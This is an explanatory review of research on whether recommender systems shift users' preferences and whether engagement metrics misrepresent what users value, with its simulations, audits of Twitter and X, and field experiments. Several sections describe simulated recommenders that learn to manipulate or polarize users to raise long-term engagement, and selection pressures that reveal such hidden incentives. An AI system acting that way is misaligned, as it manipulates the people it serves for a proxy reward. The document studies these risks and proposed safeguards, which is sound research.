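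People may also resist this influence. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who sometimes deliberately ignore recommendations to protect their initial preferences. Under one strategy it analyzes, the recommendations eventually stop affecting the user's opinion directly. Some users would prefer this strategy even though they consume less under it. Most of the older simulations assume that people are influenced by whatever they see, so they probably overstate how much preferences drift in users who watch for it.

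### Changes that only look like new tastes

Clicks on A can also rise while everyone's tastes stay the same. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a feed that underestimates how much someone likes a category. The feed rarely shows the category, so it never collects the clicks that would correct the mistake. If a temporary campaign shows the category more often, the feed gets the missing data and keeps showing more of it after the campaign ends. In the example above, the user's liking for A might have been 0.9 all along, while the system's estimate of it rose from 0.45.

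The mix of users on a platform can also change. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes a simulated platform that starts with equal numbers of two kinds of user. New users replace those who leave, and the group that likes the platform's content more comes to dominate. Average clicks on that content rise even if no individual has changed. Researchers who compare this year's users with last year's could mistake this for a shift in preferences, so they need to follow the same people over time, including those who quit.

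### Selection can reward what training ignores

Training a system only on immediate responses may not keep it myopic. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a game in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses half a point now but adds a full point in the next round. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 points a round, while one that always defects averages −0.5. A myopic learner should defect, because it counts only the current round.

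With ordinary training, the learners defected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. The learners then often cooperated, especially in large populations. Each one still learned only from its current reward, but those that happened to cooperate tended to score better, so the selection step copied them. Krueger and colleagues say that selection revealed an incentive to cooperate that had been hidden from the learners.

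Q-learning, a common learning method, failed the test even without selection. In three of five runs, the supposedly myopic learner kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. Its current move usually matched its previous one, so it tended to cooperate in the same rounds in which it received the benefit of having cooperated before, which made cooperation look better than it was.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Users became more interested in any topic they saw, and they used the service more if the top article suited them. When selection operated on a population of 20 recommenders, accuracy improved faster, and users' interests changed faster and further. Selection increased a drift that the researchers had built into the simulation, and it did so only for recommenders that were more than 60% accurate.

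Platforms' tests of new rankers select in a way similar to Krueger and colleagues' experiment, since a ranker gets credit for any later clicks that come from changed tastes. The comparison is loose, though, because the experiment selected among recommenders every ten steps, while a platform compares a few rankers over days or weeks. Interconnects' *How all machine learning becomes reinforcement learning* makes the related point that a deployed model affects the data its successor learns from, which can bias the system over time even if its engineers never meant to use reinforcement learning.

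As a remedy, they proposed rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that none would stay to benefit from the changes it had made. On a platform, this would mean regularly moving users from one ranker to another. Rotation largely worked in the game but not in the news simulation. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) later tried rotation in a version of the news simulation. It slowed the drift at first, but it also made the recommenders more accurate, which eventually led to more drift.

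### A recommender that learns to polarize

Selection can introduce a long-term incentive by accident, but designers usually build one into reinforcement learning. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) tested how a system would act on that incentive. They define *user tampering* as influencing a user's opinions through recommendations as part of a strategy to raise long-term engagement. A system exploits the possibility of tampering if it would have learned to make different recommendations had they not affected preferences.

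This definition compares two worlds, so nobody can apply it directly to a live platform. It is also broad enough that, taken literally, it would cover the myopic feed in the first example, which stays with A only because an earlier showing changed the user.

In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a recommender showed each user 30 political posts, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on any other post. Posts from the opposing side made users more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a 75% chance. The researchers based this rule on studies in which opposing views hardened real users' opinions.

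The recommender learned a strategy with three phases. For a left-wing user, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying the user's politics. In the second quarter, it showed mostly right-wing posts, which the user rarely clicked. The user became more left-wing, and the recommender then showed left-wing posts. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it showed centrists, whom it could not polarize, what they already liked. The same phases appeared with users who had not been part of its training.

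A myopic system would not have chosen the second phase, because it loses too many clicks. Showing a strongly left-wing user seven or eight right-wing posts instead of left-wing ones loses about two clicks. If these posts raised the user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts to the 75% limit, the last 15 posts would get about five more clicks than before.

Yet a much simpler recommender did about as well. It chose at random for the first third of the session and then stayed with whichever source had earned the most clicks per post. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, since training repeatedly settled on polarizing people when a safer strategy would have earned a similar reward. But the result also suggests that tampering gained little, even in a simulation designed to make it possible. The simulation was also very simple, with three sources, five training users and no outside influences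 on anyone's opinions.

### How far ahead do platforms optimize?

The main simulations date from 2019 to 2022, and companies have since published several live tests of longer-horizon training. *Optimizing Long-term Value for Auction-Based Recommender Systems via On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Bhandari and colleagues, 2023) explains that recommenders in online advertising typically optimize immediate returns and neglect the effect on later behavior. The paper's system, tested at Meta, used reinforcement learning to account for later engagement and beat the production system on long-term engagement.

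*RecoMind* (2025) compares the two kinds of optimization in a test on 40 million users of a video platform. One system was trained by reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over a whole session, and the other chose the best next video. People watched 8.85% more videos with the session-level system, and watches of at least ten seconds rose by 15.81%. These gains are large, but a session is a short period, and the gains might have come from better pacing and variety, which need not change anyone's tastes.

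Pinterest has trained systems on longer-term behavior. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a ranker trained partly to predict whether people would return within a week to images they had saved. In a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group, clicks on revisited images rose by 0.95% to 1.42%. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* describes a newer Pinterest system that rewards behaviors that predict more frequent use. The company tested it on the home feed for three to four weeks, with 1.5% of traffic.

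Some of the largest platforms therefore use longer-horizon training, although the Pinterest and *RecoMind* systems look ahead only a session or a few weeks, while someone's politics might change over months. Companies choose which tests to publish, so these papers can't show what share of the industry trains this way.

### Would a real system find the strategy?

In 2021, a skeptical reader of Russell's book granted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would learn to change its users. For current systems, they expected any gain from changing users to be swamped by noise and by the much larger gain from showing people what they already like. The reader also distinguished changing someone's preferences from giving them information. A person who discovers a YouTube channel may watch its next ten videos because they now know about it, without any change in their tastes.

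Noise is a weaker obstacle to a whole platform than to a system learning about one person. Suppose people make 10 clicks a day on average, with a standard deviation of 15. The smallest difference that a test can reliably detect is about four standard deviations divided by the square root of the group size. With 12 million users per group, as in the Pinterest test, this is

4 × 15 / √12,000,000 ≈ 0.017 clicks a day

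or 0.17% of the average. If one ranker changed tastes enough to raise clicks by 0.2%, a test that lasted long enough for the change to happen could detect the rise. But engineers would see only that this ranker got more clicks, and they might keep it without knowing why.

The stronger half of the objection is that a new ranker that gains 2% by matching people better will beat the old one regardless of how it affects their tastes. An effect on tastes would decide the result only between rankers that match people about equally well. The skeptic also argued that extreme political posts get clicks right away, so training might favor them even if they never made anyone more predictable. A feed full of extreme posts is therefore poor evidence that a system has learned to change people's tastes.

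The objection makes it unlikely that the feeds of 2021 had learned anything like the three-phase strategy in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation. It is a weaker argument against drift, because the myopic system in the first example changed the user with one exploratory showing, without having to learn that the change would increase its reward.

### Predicting a shift before launch

If harmful shifts can happen without a plan, a company needs to predict them before it launches a new recommender. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2022) proposes estimating how a recommender would change people's preferences, judging whether the change looks safe, and training the recommender to avoid unsafe changes.

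The researchers first train a model of the user on past records of what people saw and chose. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the model estimates them and then predicts the person's next choice with a fixed formula, which gives better-liked items a higher chance of being chosen. If the predictions match the real choices, the estimated preferences are probably reasonable. To test a new recommender, the researchers let it select items to show the simulated user, simulate the user's choice, add that choice to the history and repeat.

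Carroll and colleagues then decide which changes are safe, without trying to define good preferences. They list a few *safe shifts*, which together form a *trust region*, and treat anything far outside it as suspect. One safe shift is for preferences to stay as they were at the start. Another, which they call a natural shift, is for preferences to change as they would if the feed chose items at random.

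To measure how far a recommender departs from a safe shift, they take the items it showed and compare two numbers. One is how much the user engaged with those items. The other is how much the same user would have engaged with them after a safe shift. A large difference means the items appeal mainly to the person the feed has created. Penalizing these differences during training amounts to maximizing

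engagement now + ν₁ × engagement under initial preferences + ν₂ × engagement under natural preferences

where ν₁ and ν₂ set the strength of the penalty. In the experiments, all three terms had equal weight.

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users because they needed to know the true preferences. Preferences were directions on a circle. All users started near 130 degrees, and in certain other directions their choices became more predictable, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving them there. The table gives total scores when the researchers knew exactly how preferences changed:

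| Engagement judged by | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic with penalty | Long-horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one. But its recommendations had no value when judged by the users' initial preferences. It had pushed nearly everyone toward the same place on the circle. The myopic recommender pushed them the same way, though less strongly.

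The penalty kept users closer to the safe shifts, but engagement under the long-horizon recommender fell from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call the drop slight, but it is about 30% and leaves engagement below that of the plain myopic system. The higher sums are also less impressive than they look, because the penalized recommenders were trained to maximize that sum.

A real company would have to rely on the learned user model, which gave mixed results. A penalized long-horizon recommender trained entirely on simulated choices scored 15.52 in total, close to the 16.05 in the table. An unpenalized one trained the same way scored only 3.36, but the learned model estimated its score at 7.17. The model would have ranked the two correctly but made the worse one look much safer than it was.

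Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the setting so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive, and that real people's preferences are more complicated. Their idea of a natural shift is also debatable, because a random feed still influences people, as it did in Jiang and colleagues' simulation, and few people would naturally develop their tastes by looking at random posts.

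### Taking away the incentive

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt propose leaving preferences out of the objective. They call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by influencing it deliberately. Political beliefs are one of their examples. Their method, a *path-specific objective*, gives a system no credit for rewards it obtains by changing something delicate.

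To do this, the training procedure scores each action as if the delicate part had developed in some default way. In the first example, the simplest default is that the user's taste for A stays at its current level. Ten showings of A would then score 10 × 0.45 = 4.5, which is less than the 5.0 for neutral items, so even a long-horizon system would show the neutral items. But if an exploratory showing raised the user's taste for A to 0.55, the system would switch to A. The training gives the system no incentive to change the user's taste deliberately, but the system will still exploit a change that has already happened.

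Farquhar and colleagues tested three versions of the method in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation. All three reduced the drift in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and they added less than 15% to the training time. None stopped the drift entirely, because users became more interested in whatever they saw. Accurate recommendations therefore still changed users' preferences, and even a random recommender caused some drift.

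The method is therefore safe only if the delicate thing is also *stable*, meaning that accidental influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already face influences from many directions. But they add that the posts someone finds most interesting, given their current views, might be the same ones that would radicalize them, in which case a system could radicalize people just by showing them interesting posts.

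The method is also hard to apply because, beyond a single step, experiments alone can't measure how much of a reward came through changes in the user's preferences. Developers need extra assumptions or a simulation of the user, so the method depends on the same kind of user model as Carroll and colleagues' penalty. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that if someone becomes interested in politics on their own, a system that relies on a frozen model of their old tastes will keep showing them too little political content.

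Dean and Morgenstern take the opposite approach and try to keep preferences from changing. If the available items are varied enough, their algorithm can mix recommendations so that the effects on the user's tastes roughly cancel out, leaving them close to where they began. This might suit a news feed, but it would frustrate someone who signed up to develop a taste for opera.

### Which changes would people welcome?

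In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) object that both Carroll and colleagues' penalty and path-specific objectives need to account for *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about one's own preferences. Someone with a guilty pleasure, for example, likes a film but wishes they didn't. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so as not to miss out on dishes that contain them. A recommender that gradually made mushrooms appealing would help this person, even though it would change their preferences a lot.

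In the first example, A could be chess lessons or gambling videos, and every number would be the same. Ashton and Franklin argue that causal analysis alone can't distinguish the two cases, because they differ in what the user thinks of the change. People also care how a change comes about. Someone may be happy to become interested in politics by reading about it but object to a company steering them toward that interest.

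*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formalizes this difficulty. Most models of AI decisions assume that a person has one fixed reward function. This paper allows a person's reward function to change and lets the AI system's actions influence which one they have next. An objective then has to specify whether to use the person's judgment before or after the change. Suppose, in the first example, that click probability measures how much the user likes an item. Ten showings of A are worth 4.5 by the user's initial taste, less than the 5.0 for neutral items, but 9.0 by their final taste. The paper compares eight reasonable definitions of alignment and finds that each may either permit undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical.

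The more recent *Constructive Alignment* proposes limiting influence without forbidding it. Its method, *bounded influence*, restricts how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences in a given period. Like Carroll and colleagues' method, it compares the preferences expected under the system with those expected under a baseline. But its choice of baseline depends on the person's culture and stage of life, so a limit that suits an adult's news feed might be wrong for a teenager's. Bounded influence would catch a sudden push toward gambling, but it would allow a gradual one, just as it would allow a gradual interest in chess.

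Ashton and Franklin suggest consulting users, either by warning them how an item might change them, as film ratings warn about content, or by showing them what the recommender has inferred about their tastes and letting them correct it. Such warnings require predicting well how each item affects people, which is the hard part of Carroll and colleagues' method. Ashton and Franklin also concede that a recommender might learn to change people's meta-preferences so that they approve of what it does to them, but leave open how easy that would be.

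## Is engagement a poor stand-in for what people value?

A feed can serve people badly without changing what they want, just by ranking posts on a metric that doesn't match what they value. This problem is called objective misspecification.

Suppose a platform gives a like 1 point and a reply 15, and counts nothing else. Post A explains a new bus timetable, and post B mocks people who take the bus. Their ranking scores are:

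A: (1 × 0.10) + (15 × 0.005) = 0.175

B: (1 × 0.04) + (15 × 0.02) = 0.34

B ranks first, although people are more than twice as likely to like A. Suppose the platform also asks users to rate how much they value such posts from 0 to 1, and they rate A 0.6 and B 0.2. If the platform adds these ratings to the scores with a weight of 1, A gets 0.775 and B gets 0.54, so A ranks first. Any weight above about 0.41 would also put A first. The platform could get the same result without a survey by cutting the reply weight below 4.

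Even with better predictions, the platform would still have to decide what a reply means, and whether to rely on people's clicks or their answers when the two disagree.

### How a well-meaning platform can go wrong

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of people who sometimes choose things they don't want. It introduces the model with the example of a party guest who absentmindedly eats a whole bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, while the guest is hoping that someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the same guest might have been glad of the refill.

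In the model, a user looks at posts one at a time. Each post is worth v̄ on average, and looking at it costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each post, the user still wants more with probability q. Once they have had enough, further posts are worth nothing to them, but they may not leave. With probability p, a post triggers an impulse to look at the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness". The average session length T and the average net value S of a visit are

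T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each equation covers the posts that the user wanted to see. The second covers the posts they looked at on impulse after they had seen enough, which lengthen the session and waste their time. If S would be negative, the user stays away.

The platform can observe T but not S. With v̄ = 2 and W = 1, four feeds compare as follows:

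| Feed | q | p | Posts per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More moreish | 0.90 | 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| Very moreish | 0.90 | 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

People stay on the last two feeds for about the same time, but one is worth twenty times as much to them. Both would score higher than the original on a test that measured only session length.

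Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the platform can change only moreishness, the feed with the longest sessions has zero net value to the user. In this example, sessions are longest at p ≈ 0.91, at 20 posts. If p rises any further, the user quits. The company would see engagement climb steadily and then drop to zero without warning, which fits the familiar case of a heavy user who suddenly deletes their account.

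Moreish posts can also be better posts. If each post's value in the example rose with moreishness, so that v̄ = 2 + p, the net value of a visit would rise from 10 to a peak of about 14.7 at p ≈ 0.68, then fall to zero at p ≈ 0.95, where sessions are longest. Raising engagement would therefore help users up to the peak and harm them after it, and no one could tell from session length alone when the peak had passed.

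The platform in this model aims only to make its users happy, but it still needs the right way to measure whether they are. This weakens the Netflix engineer's argument that a subscription company's interests should match its users'. The model does not estimate how moreish any real feed is. It also assumes that people's reflective wishes are their real ones, which someone who enjoys an idle hour of videos might dispute.

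### Can return visits separate value from impulse?

In the model, impulse keeps people scrolling, but they decide whether to visit on reflection. Return visits might therefore reveal something that session length doesn't. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) built a method on this idea in *System-2 Recommenders*, named after psychologists' term for deliberate thinking. They assume that a visit can bring someone back either because it was gratifying or because it was useful, and that the effect of gratification fades sooner. In a simplified form, the rate at which a user returns at time t is

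λ(t) = μ + Σᵢ [gᵢe^(−a(t − tᵢ)) + uᵢe^(−b(t − tᵢ))], with a > b

Here μ is the user's usual rate of visits, and tᵢ is the time of an earlier visit i. That visit's gratification gᵢ fades quickly, at rate a, while its usefulness uᵢ fades slowly, at rate b. An evening of celebrity gossip might bring someone back the next morning but have no effect a week later, whereas a good recipe might still bring them back after a month. With enough records of when people return, a platform could estimate the two effects separately and rank posts by usefulness.

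Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, where the assumption about fading was true by design. Real habits can last for years, and the method would count a lasting compulsion as usefulness.

Some evidence suggests that people would rather return to a service that recommends what they wish they wanted. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on people's actual preferences with those based on their ideal preferences. People were more likely to choose the items that matched their actual preferences, and they enjoyed them more. But they felt that their time was less well spent, and they were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. These were stated intentions, so they might still have returned to that service out of habit.

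### What Twitter's ranking amplified

Milli and colleagues audited Twitter in February 2023 to find out whether engagement and stated preference diverge. They recruited 806 US users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown each person. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

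That last question matters because people could still want an angrier feed. Someone may follow an account mainly for its angry posts but have no way to ask for only those. If so, a ranking algorithm that picked them out would help the user.

The table compares the tweets the algorithm selected with the most recent tweets. The differences are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely ratings vary. Researchers often call a difference of 0.2 SD small and 0.5 SD medium.

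| Outcome | Difference (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of political opponents after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader's happiness after reading | +0.12 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets: all tweets | +0.06 |
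| Reader wants to see such tweets: political tweets only | −0.18 |

Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection, but they liked its political tweets slightly less than the recent ones. The clearest evidence of misspecification is therefore limited to politics. Twitter's own experiments had found that engagement-based ranking increases the time people spend on the platform, but for political tweets, more time did not mean that people were seeing more of what they wanted.

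Milli and colleagues expected the algorithm's tweets to leave readers happier and less angry, because platforms test whether their rankers bring people back. Readers were happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Testing for return visits would not necessarily distinguish these reactions, since strong feelings of any kind might bring someone back.

The audit covered a single point in time, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users generally. Twitter's ranked timeline also included accounts that users did not follow, so some of the differences may come from the wider pool of tweets. But *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) also found that the algorithm amplified emotional and toxic tweets. Neither audit can show whether the tweets had lasting effects on people's attitudes. That would require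 experiments over weeks or months.

### The 2026 study of provocative posts on X

404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) was one of several news reports in August about the study by Epstein and colleagues. The study measured which values posts expressed rather than how provocative they were. The researchers collected participants' feeds in September and October 2024 and used a language model to label the values in each post. They looked only at posts from accounts the participant already followed and checked which of these the algorithm promoted. This avoids the problem of the wider pool of posts in the Twitter audit.

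The researchers compared the order in which each person ranked 19 values with how strongly each value featured in their feed. A correlation of 1 would mean the two orders were the same, and −1 that they were exactly reversed. For posts from the accounts people followed, the average correlation was 0.30, so people generally chose accounts that shared their values. For the values the algorithm promoted among those posts, the average correlation was −0.15.

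To explain the difference, Epstein and colleagues examined which posts people reacted to in the next 24 hours:

| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, and only their replies went to posts with little or no connection to them. Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026), a summary for general readers, is therefore too broad when it attributes the mismatch to people engaging more with content they disagree with.

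Replies were only 6.8% of these reactions, but in 2023 X weighted a reply 27 times as heavily as a like. If all the other reactions had been likes, replies would have contributed about two-thirds of the points. Under the August 2026 weights, which count a reply as ten likes, they would have contributed about 42%. A rare reaction can therefore dominate a score, and the weight on replies may be a larger problem than the use of engagement in general.

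The evidence for this explanation is thin. The researchers had value labels for 961 reactions from 149 people, which would include only about 65 replies. They did not change anyone's feed, and they say future work must test the mechanism causally. The algorithm mostly promoted posts about tradition, security and following rules, and it demoted posts about caring for others. Posts popular across the platform tended to fit Republicans' values better than Democrats'. A Democrat's feed might therefore conflict with their values because of how everyone else reacted, even if they never replied to anything.

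The partisan gap appeared again when the researchers repeated the study. The correlation was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. Perhaps X's ranking conflicts with the values of some groups of users and has little relation to those of others.

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), people chose the values they wanted their feeds to promote, and the resulting order of posts did not correlate with the order in their engagement-based feeds. This suggests that engagement is a poor measure of the values people choose. They might not be happier with the new order, though, because a post can express someone's values and still be on a subject that bores them.

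### Two companies that changed their weights

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded to the study by saying the company had already fixed the problem. According to 404 Media, he said predicted replies had been the largest cause of ragebait (posts that provoke anger to get a reaction). In July 2026, X multiplied the effect of predicted replies by 15 when the post came from a friend. Bier said this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

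In the opening example, if A came from a friend and B from a stranger, this change would raise A's score to

0.10 + (15 × 15 × 0.005) = 1.225

and put it well ahead of B's 0.34. The company would not have to ask anyone what they value. But the change assumes that people want to see the friends' posts that they are likely to reply to, and some of those replies will be angry too.

Facebook's 2018 change to favor "meaningful social interactions" was a similar attempt on a larger scale. The company thought that exchanges with friends and family were better for people than passively watching videos. According to internal documents that The Wall Street Journal reported on in 2021, the new scoring gave a like 1 point, a reaction such as an angry face 5, and a substantial comment 30. Comments are a plausible sign of a meaningful exchange, but people also comment when they are furious. Facebook's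 own researchers warned that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage to get more comments.

The Washington Post reported in 2021 that Facebook later reduced the weight on angry reactions in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. The company's data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content but were just as active. At least for this signal, Facebook could improve the feed without reducing activity. The episode also illustrates that replacing one form of engagement with another can open a new gap between engagement and what people value, even when the change is meant to improve users' well-being.

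### The case for engagement

Engagement data are far more plentiful than survey answers, and they help predict whether people will stay with a service. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, longer sessions mean happier users when the platform improves content that has no moreishness (the pull to keep consuming). On Twitter, a ranking built on engagement selected tweets that people liked slightly better overall.

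Engagement is still an incomplete guide to retention. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop at which 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that using survey answers in ranking can improve retention. So a company that cared only about keeping its users would have a reason to ask them what they want.

Heavy users also tend to be less critical of algorithmic feeds. In YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46% of Americans preferred a chronological feed and 26% an algorithmic one. Among the heaviest social media users, 38% preferred a chronological feed and 44% an algorithmic one. If algorithmic ranking mainly trapped people, we might expect its heaviest users to resent it most.

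But people who like algorithmic feeds may simply use social media more. Age could also explain part of the difference. Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026), reporting on YouGov's findings at the end of August, noted that preferences depend strongly on age. In an earlier YouGov poll, adults under 30 preferred algorithmic feeds by 51% to 30%, while older adults preferred chronological ones by 57% to 16%. Sky TG24 suggests that frequent users adapt to the algorithm and learn to like it, which would be a preference shift. Someone who prefers an algorithmic feed to a chronological one might still want an algorithmic feed with fewer arguments.

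A stronger defense is that people's answers can be misleading too. Economists have traditionally trusted choices more than answers, because answers may not predict behavior and participants may say what they think a researcher wants to hear. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults' choices for an ideal feed partly reflected concerns about what other people should see. Participants also judged the feed as a whole, for example by whether it balanced different perspectives, which a survey that asks about one post at a time would miss.

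Milli and colleagues found another bias when they selected the ten tweets each person most wanted to see from the roughly twenty they had rated. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's selection, but they were less partisan almost entirely because fewer came from the reader's political opponents. Compared with the algorithm's selection, they contained less hostility toward the reader's own side but about as much toward the other side.

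This result depends on a small pool of tweets. The engagement algorithm had chosen about half of them, so the pool may have contained few civil posts from the other side. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favor of those without hostility, the feed became much less hostile and people did not see more from their own side. A simple tie-breaking rule can therefore correct some of the bias in people's answers.

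A biased survey can still improve a ranking. In the opening example, users valued A 0.4 more than B, but with a weight of 1 on their answers, A needs a lead of only 0.165 to rank first. A would still belong at the top even if more than half of the measured difference were bias. If people valued the two posts almost equally, a much smaller bias could put the wrong one first.

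## Do ranked feeds change what people think? The field experiments

Comparing the political opinions of heavy and light users of a feed can't show whether the feed changed anyone's mind, because people with strong opinions may spend more time there. In a field experiment, researchers randomly assign real users to different feeds, so that the groups differ only by chance at the start, and survey them afterward. Few large experiments on ranking were available when Rohin Shah complained in 2021 that the evidence of harm was weak. Researchers have since run several, and the results depend on the platform, how they changed the feed and which opinions they asked about.

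### Turning the algorithm off on Facebook and Instagram

In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a sample of consenting users from the usual ranked feed to one that showed the newest posts first. The experiment lasted three months during the 2020 US election. People on the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences.

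The researchers found no measurable change in how far apart people were on political issues, in their political knowledge, or in *affective polarization*, which is hostility toward the opposing party and its supporters.

One possible reason is that the changes in content offset each other. Seeing more untrustworthy posts might make someone more hostile, while seeing fewer insults might make them less so. But experiments that changed one kind of content at a time also found little effect. In Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, Andrew Guess discusses a companion experiment that cut posts from like-minded sources on Facebook by about a third for three months and had no effect on polarization. AdNews' *STUDY* (2026), a news report, describes an experiment published in July that cut content from untrustworthy sources by about 70% for more than 15,000 Facebook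 and Instagram users over three months. The researchers found no measurable effect on belief in false claims, trust in mainstream media or polarization, even among people who had previously seen the most misinformation.

Facebook also changed its algorithm during the 2020 experiment. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that the company made temporary emergency changes after the election to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud, and that Guess and colleagues did not account for them. These changes may have made the ranked feed look better than usual compared with the chronological one. This mainly affects the finding about untrustworthy content. The effect on the attitude findings is less clear, since the 70% cut did not change attitudes either.

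### Turning it on and off on X

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment conducted in the summer of 2023 without X's cooperation. X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

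At the start, 76% of participants were using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% the chronological one. The random assignment therefore produced four groups, two of which had to switch:

| Outcome at the end (%) | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for sharing Republican policy priorities | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
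| Calls investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

Among people who began on the chronological feed, turning on the algorithm moved opinions in a conservative direction. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.7) to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely (0.8 to 10.2) to say that the criminal investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable. The direction is fairly clear, but the data are reasonably compatible with true shifts as small as less than one point or as large as nearly twice the estimates.

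Gauthier and colleagues also combined related questions into broader measures. Turning the algorithm on shifted policy priorities by 0.11 standard deviations, views on the Trump investigations by 0.08, and views on the war in Ukraine by 0.12, toward the Kremlin's position. These effects are small. With so many questions, some differences will appear by chance, so the researchers also combined all the policy and news questions into a single index, which moved by 0.12 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce a difference that large only about four times in a thousand.

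Neither party loyalty nor affective polarization changed. The University of St.Gallen, one of the researchers' universities, suggests in its statement *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* that opinions on current issues shift faster than deeper political identities, which might take much longer than seven weeks to change. The shift in opinions seems to have come mostly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably.

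Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect. A small sample can't explain this, because this part of the experiment had 3,759 people, three times as many as the other part. The index of all political attitudes moved by 0.017 standard deviations, and its reported P value implies a confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06. If turning the algorithm off had reversed the effect of turning it on, the index would have moved by about −0.12, far outside that range.

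### Why turning it off may not undo it

Gauthier and colleagues favor the explanation that the algorithm changes whom people follow. Suppose it shows a woman a conservative activist's posts in July, and she follows him. If she returns to the chronological feed in September, she will still see his posts, because that feed consists of posts from the accounts she follows.

Their data fit this account. People who switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, but not liberal ones. If they had gone back to the chronological feed at the end of the experiment, they would have seen 60% more posts by conservative accounts than people who had used that feed throughout. But turning the algorithm off had no significant effect on the kinds of accounts people followed.

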